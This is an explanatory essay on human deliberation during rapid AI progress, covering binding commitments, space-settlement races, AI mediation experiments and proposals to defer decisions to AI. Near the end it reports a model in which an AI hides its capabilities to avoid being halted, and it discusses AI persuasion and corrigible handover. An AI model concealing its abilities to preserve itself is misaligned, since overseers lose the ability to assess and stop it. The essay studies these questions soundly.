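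Commitments can settle a decision much faster than fighting does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "treaty bots", third-party AI systems that would enforce an agreement between two countries. Such an agreement could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it. A country could also irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack.

Bob's AI might use this technology to announce that it will attack unless Alice agrees within an hour to accept a permanent half share of everything. If her AI may sign only agreements that she can leave, it has to refuse, and she has to hope that Bob's AI is bluffing. Even in friendly negotiations, she would probably get worse terms, because partners can't rely on a promise that she is free to break. Christiano favours restricting some kinds of binding commitment for everyone. If nobody could make them, Alice would lose nothing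 by keeping her options open.

Money is the easiest thing to delegate, because Alice can spend it on almost anything later. Resources that belong to whoever reaches them first are much harder to delegate, and the largest of these are in space.

### Whether ten years is realistic

A race to settle other star systems could shorten the time people have to decide, because whoever arrives first might keep a system forever if settlers can easily defend it once they hold it. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that launching 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. The probes would carry machinery to build a new civilisation, and could reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade.

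The researcher Lukas Finnveden raised this problem with Christiano. Competition would push everyone to launch as early as possible, and some ships would soon be too far away for any discussion with the people left behind. Finnveden thought biological humans deliberate so slowly that the ships might well leave before the deliberation had finished.

Christiano estimated that each year of delay would reduce the value of settling space by only about a billionth, so even if everyone waited a century, they would lose about a ten-millionth. But a group that waited alone could lose everything to those who went ahead. Alice and Bob are therefore in the same position as the directors of Aster and Birch, and have far more to gain from waiting together.

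He conceded much of Finnveden's point about speed. He had imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation, but now thought this "might just not be realistic". His best guess was that groups would quickly agree to keep anyone who wanted to think slowly from falling far behind. Many people could then take years or decades to decide what to do with their share. He did not think even this was especially likely.

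Such an agreement can be much simpler than a plan for the future. Alice and Bob might need decades to agree on how to use distant galaxies, but only days to agree that nobody will send probes there yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a temporary ban on probes leaving the Solar System. This would still be a pause, but it would cover only one activity and leave the rest of the economy running.

Agreements about sharing power are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US and China, which could each promise to share the benefits if it builds superintelligent AI first. A country would rather be certain of 20% of the world's power than have a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once it has won, it has no such reason to share. Christiano worries that slow negotiators will miss this opportunity, because the winner will become clear while they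 are still talking. He suggests they could quickly agree to avoid learning the result until they have settled on something better.

### Whether people would think well without competition

Deliberation can go wrong even when nobody is in a hurry. People learn from talking to one another, but they can also mislead one another. Bob could use AI to find the argument most likely to persuade Alice, whether or not it is true, and her AI would then faithfully carry out the wishes Bob had given her. She could avoid this by talking only to people she trusts, but she would then hear fewer good arguments. Christiano does not expect decoupling to solve this problem.

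Under competition, a community that keeps making factual mistakes usually loses influence to others, but in a decoupled world its AI would go on protecting its share. Dai suspected that good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies that adopted them became richer and stronger, and that these habits might decay without such pressure. He guessed that poor deliberation could lose humanity more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20%, and thought competition could prevent only a small part of that loss. Neither man had much evidence about what people do with decades of secure leisure to think.

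### AI advisers

If people cannot have ten years to deliberate, they could try to do more deliberating in the time they have. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to start building AI tools that check claims and arguments as people make them, forecast the effects of policies, and tutor politicians on important issues. They also suggest AI diplomats. Two countries may fail to reach a deal because each would have to reveal a secret to show that the deal is worthwhile. AI diplomats could exchange the secrets, report only the terms they agreed on, and forget everything else.

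Public consultation could be much faster. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how American patients, doctors and campaigners helped write new rules for allocating donated kidneys. People widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

Google DeepMind built a system to help groups find common ground and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through discussion. In the experiments, members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafted several possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the top statements. The members ranked these themselves, criticised the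 winner and voted on revised versions.

The 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The preference was modest, at about 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That paper also relays a philosophical objection that a system trained to find statements people will endorse may work against the purpose of deliberation, since a group can learn a lot from a disagreement it doesn't resolve.

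The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. A session on one question still took about 15 minutes, and people must have spent nearly all of that reading, writing and ranking. A faster AI would save almost no time. An assembly with 40 questions would need ten hours of each member's time, however good the mediator was. But the AI can handle many more people at once, so a thousand groups could hold their sessions on the same afternoon.

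Later experiments with AI that joins live discussions have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money between charities. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having it. It also steered money towards particular charities and slightly reduced how much participants talked to one another. People might therefore feel that a discussion went better when the AI's main effect was to influence the outcome.

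*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with 414 people, tested whether AI could help groups choose the best candidate when the relevant information was spread among their members. An AI that assisted the whole group did best at bringing out the facts in the best candidate's favour. Even so, two or three members ended up with all of those facts in only half of the groups it assisted.

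### Sending an AI to deliberate

An AI could save people more time by taking part in the discussion for them. Low, Duys and colleagues tested this on a public website in *Habermolt* (2026). An AI agent interviews its user, remembers the user's views and joins discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion, ranks the group's proposed statements and may add one of its own. The user can correct any of this later. Habermolt thus gives AI much of the deliberating that Christiano would leave to people while AI does the competing.

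The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity scale where 1 is the maximum, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after interviewing the user about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the opinions came partly from the AI model rather than from the users.

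Checking an agent's work also takes time. The site's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions, or about 15 each. Every week the site asks each user by email to review the one action most likely to misrepresent them. A user who reviewed only these actions would need about 15 weeks to check 15 opinions, and the agent would meanwhile be writing more.

### How much faster people could decide

Suppose the members of a parliamentary committee spend 100 hours on a bill: 60 gathering evidence and drafting the text, 15 reading, and 25 consulting voters and one another. If AI did the gathering and drafting in minutes, the committee would need about 40 hours and could work two and a half times as fast. To keep up with technology that advanced ten times as fast, the members would have to do their reading and consulting in ten hours instead of 40. AI could shorten the reading with good summaries, but the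 members would then have to trust that the summaries left out nothing important.

That trust takes time to earn. A forecasting system can build a record on questions that events soon settle, such as next month's inflation, but not on a question like whether AI systems deserve legal rights, which no later event will settle. Politicians may also prefer advice that flatters them, as many already do when choosing human advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want developers to decide early whether an AI adviser should challenge its user's views or help a politician pursue narrow self-interest.

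Persuasive AI makes trust even harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. The same skill could spread false beliefs. People who know this may stubbornly ignore good advice along with bad, which would protect them from manipulation but slow their deliberation again.

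### Deferring to AI judgement

Some writers propose that people stop trying to keep up and let AI decide. Their proposals differ mainly in which decisions people would hand over.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, considers a case in which AI advances too fast for human supervisors to keep pace. People would let AI systems do nearly all the work of making successor AIs safe, handling outside threats and choosing strategy, but would keep control of long-run questions about values, such as how to govern Earth. The AI would have to remain corrigible, so people could still overrule it. This resembles Christiano's proposal in that AI handles what is urgent while people keep the questions that can wait.

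This approach requires an AI that isn't secretly working against people, does its best even on work nobody can check, and shows good judgement on questions where it gets little feedback. The AI also needs a lead over less careful rivals so that it has time to make the next generation safe. Redwood Research suggests deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because smarter ones would be harder to align.

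Such systems might run more than 30 times as fast as a person. A one-month lead would then give them at least 30 months of thinking, while their human overseers would have only one month. The essay puts the chance of success at perhaps over 90% with a lead of about that length, but only if the first AI systems are good enough when people hand over to them. It warns that handing over in a rush "poses huge risks" and argues that buying more time first would be much better.

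The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog reasons that AI could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough for a period of very rapid change. Voters already hand most decisions to elected representatives, and on this view wise AI could represent them better. As a compromise, humans might keep the nearby part of space and let AI decide what to do with the rest.

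Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for a handover to an AI. There should be strong evidence that the AI has no hidden motives. It should be good at philosophy, willing to change its values in response to better arguments, and otherwise consistent in its goals. It should be intelligent enough for the decisions it takes on. It should also prove itself on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then advise people on major decisions for a period before making them alone.

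Some of these conditions would be very hard to check. Professional philosophers could judge whether an AI argues well, but they disagree about the answers to the most important moral questions, so they could not confirm that its answers are right. An AI may also have a reason to hide what it can do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* presents a model in which even an aligned AI hides its abilities if it values continuing, expects people to halt it for being too capable, and loses little by hiding. If people had a 30% chance of catching it, it would hide whenever it lost less by hiding than 70% of what it gained by continuing.

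Handing moral decisions to AI might also be impossible to reverse. Bentham's Bulldog expects it to involve giving AI control of the legal system, and possibly granting political rights to so many digital minds that they outnumber human voters. People who changed their minds would then need the AI's agreement to take back power.

The need for speed is a good reason to let AI stop a cyber attack, but a weak reason to let it decide what is morally valuable, because few moral questions have a deadline of their own. For example, people could take centuries to decide whether distant galaxies should hold a huge number of modestly happy beings or a smaller number of very happy ones, as long as nobody sends probes to colonize those galaxies first.
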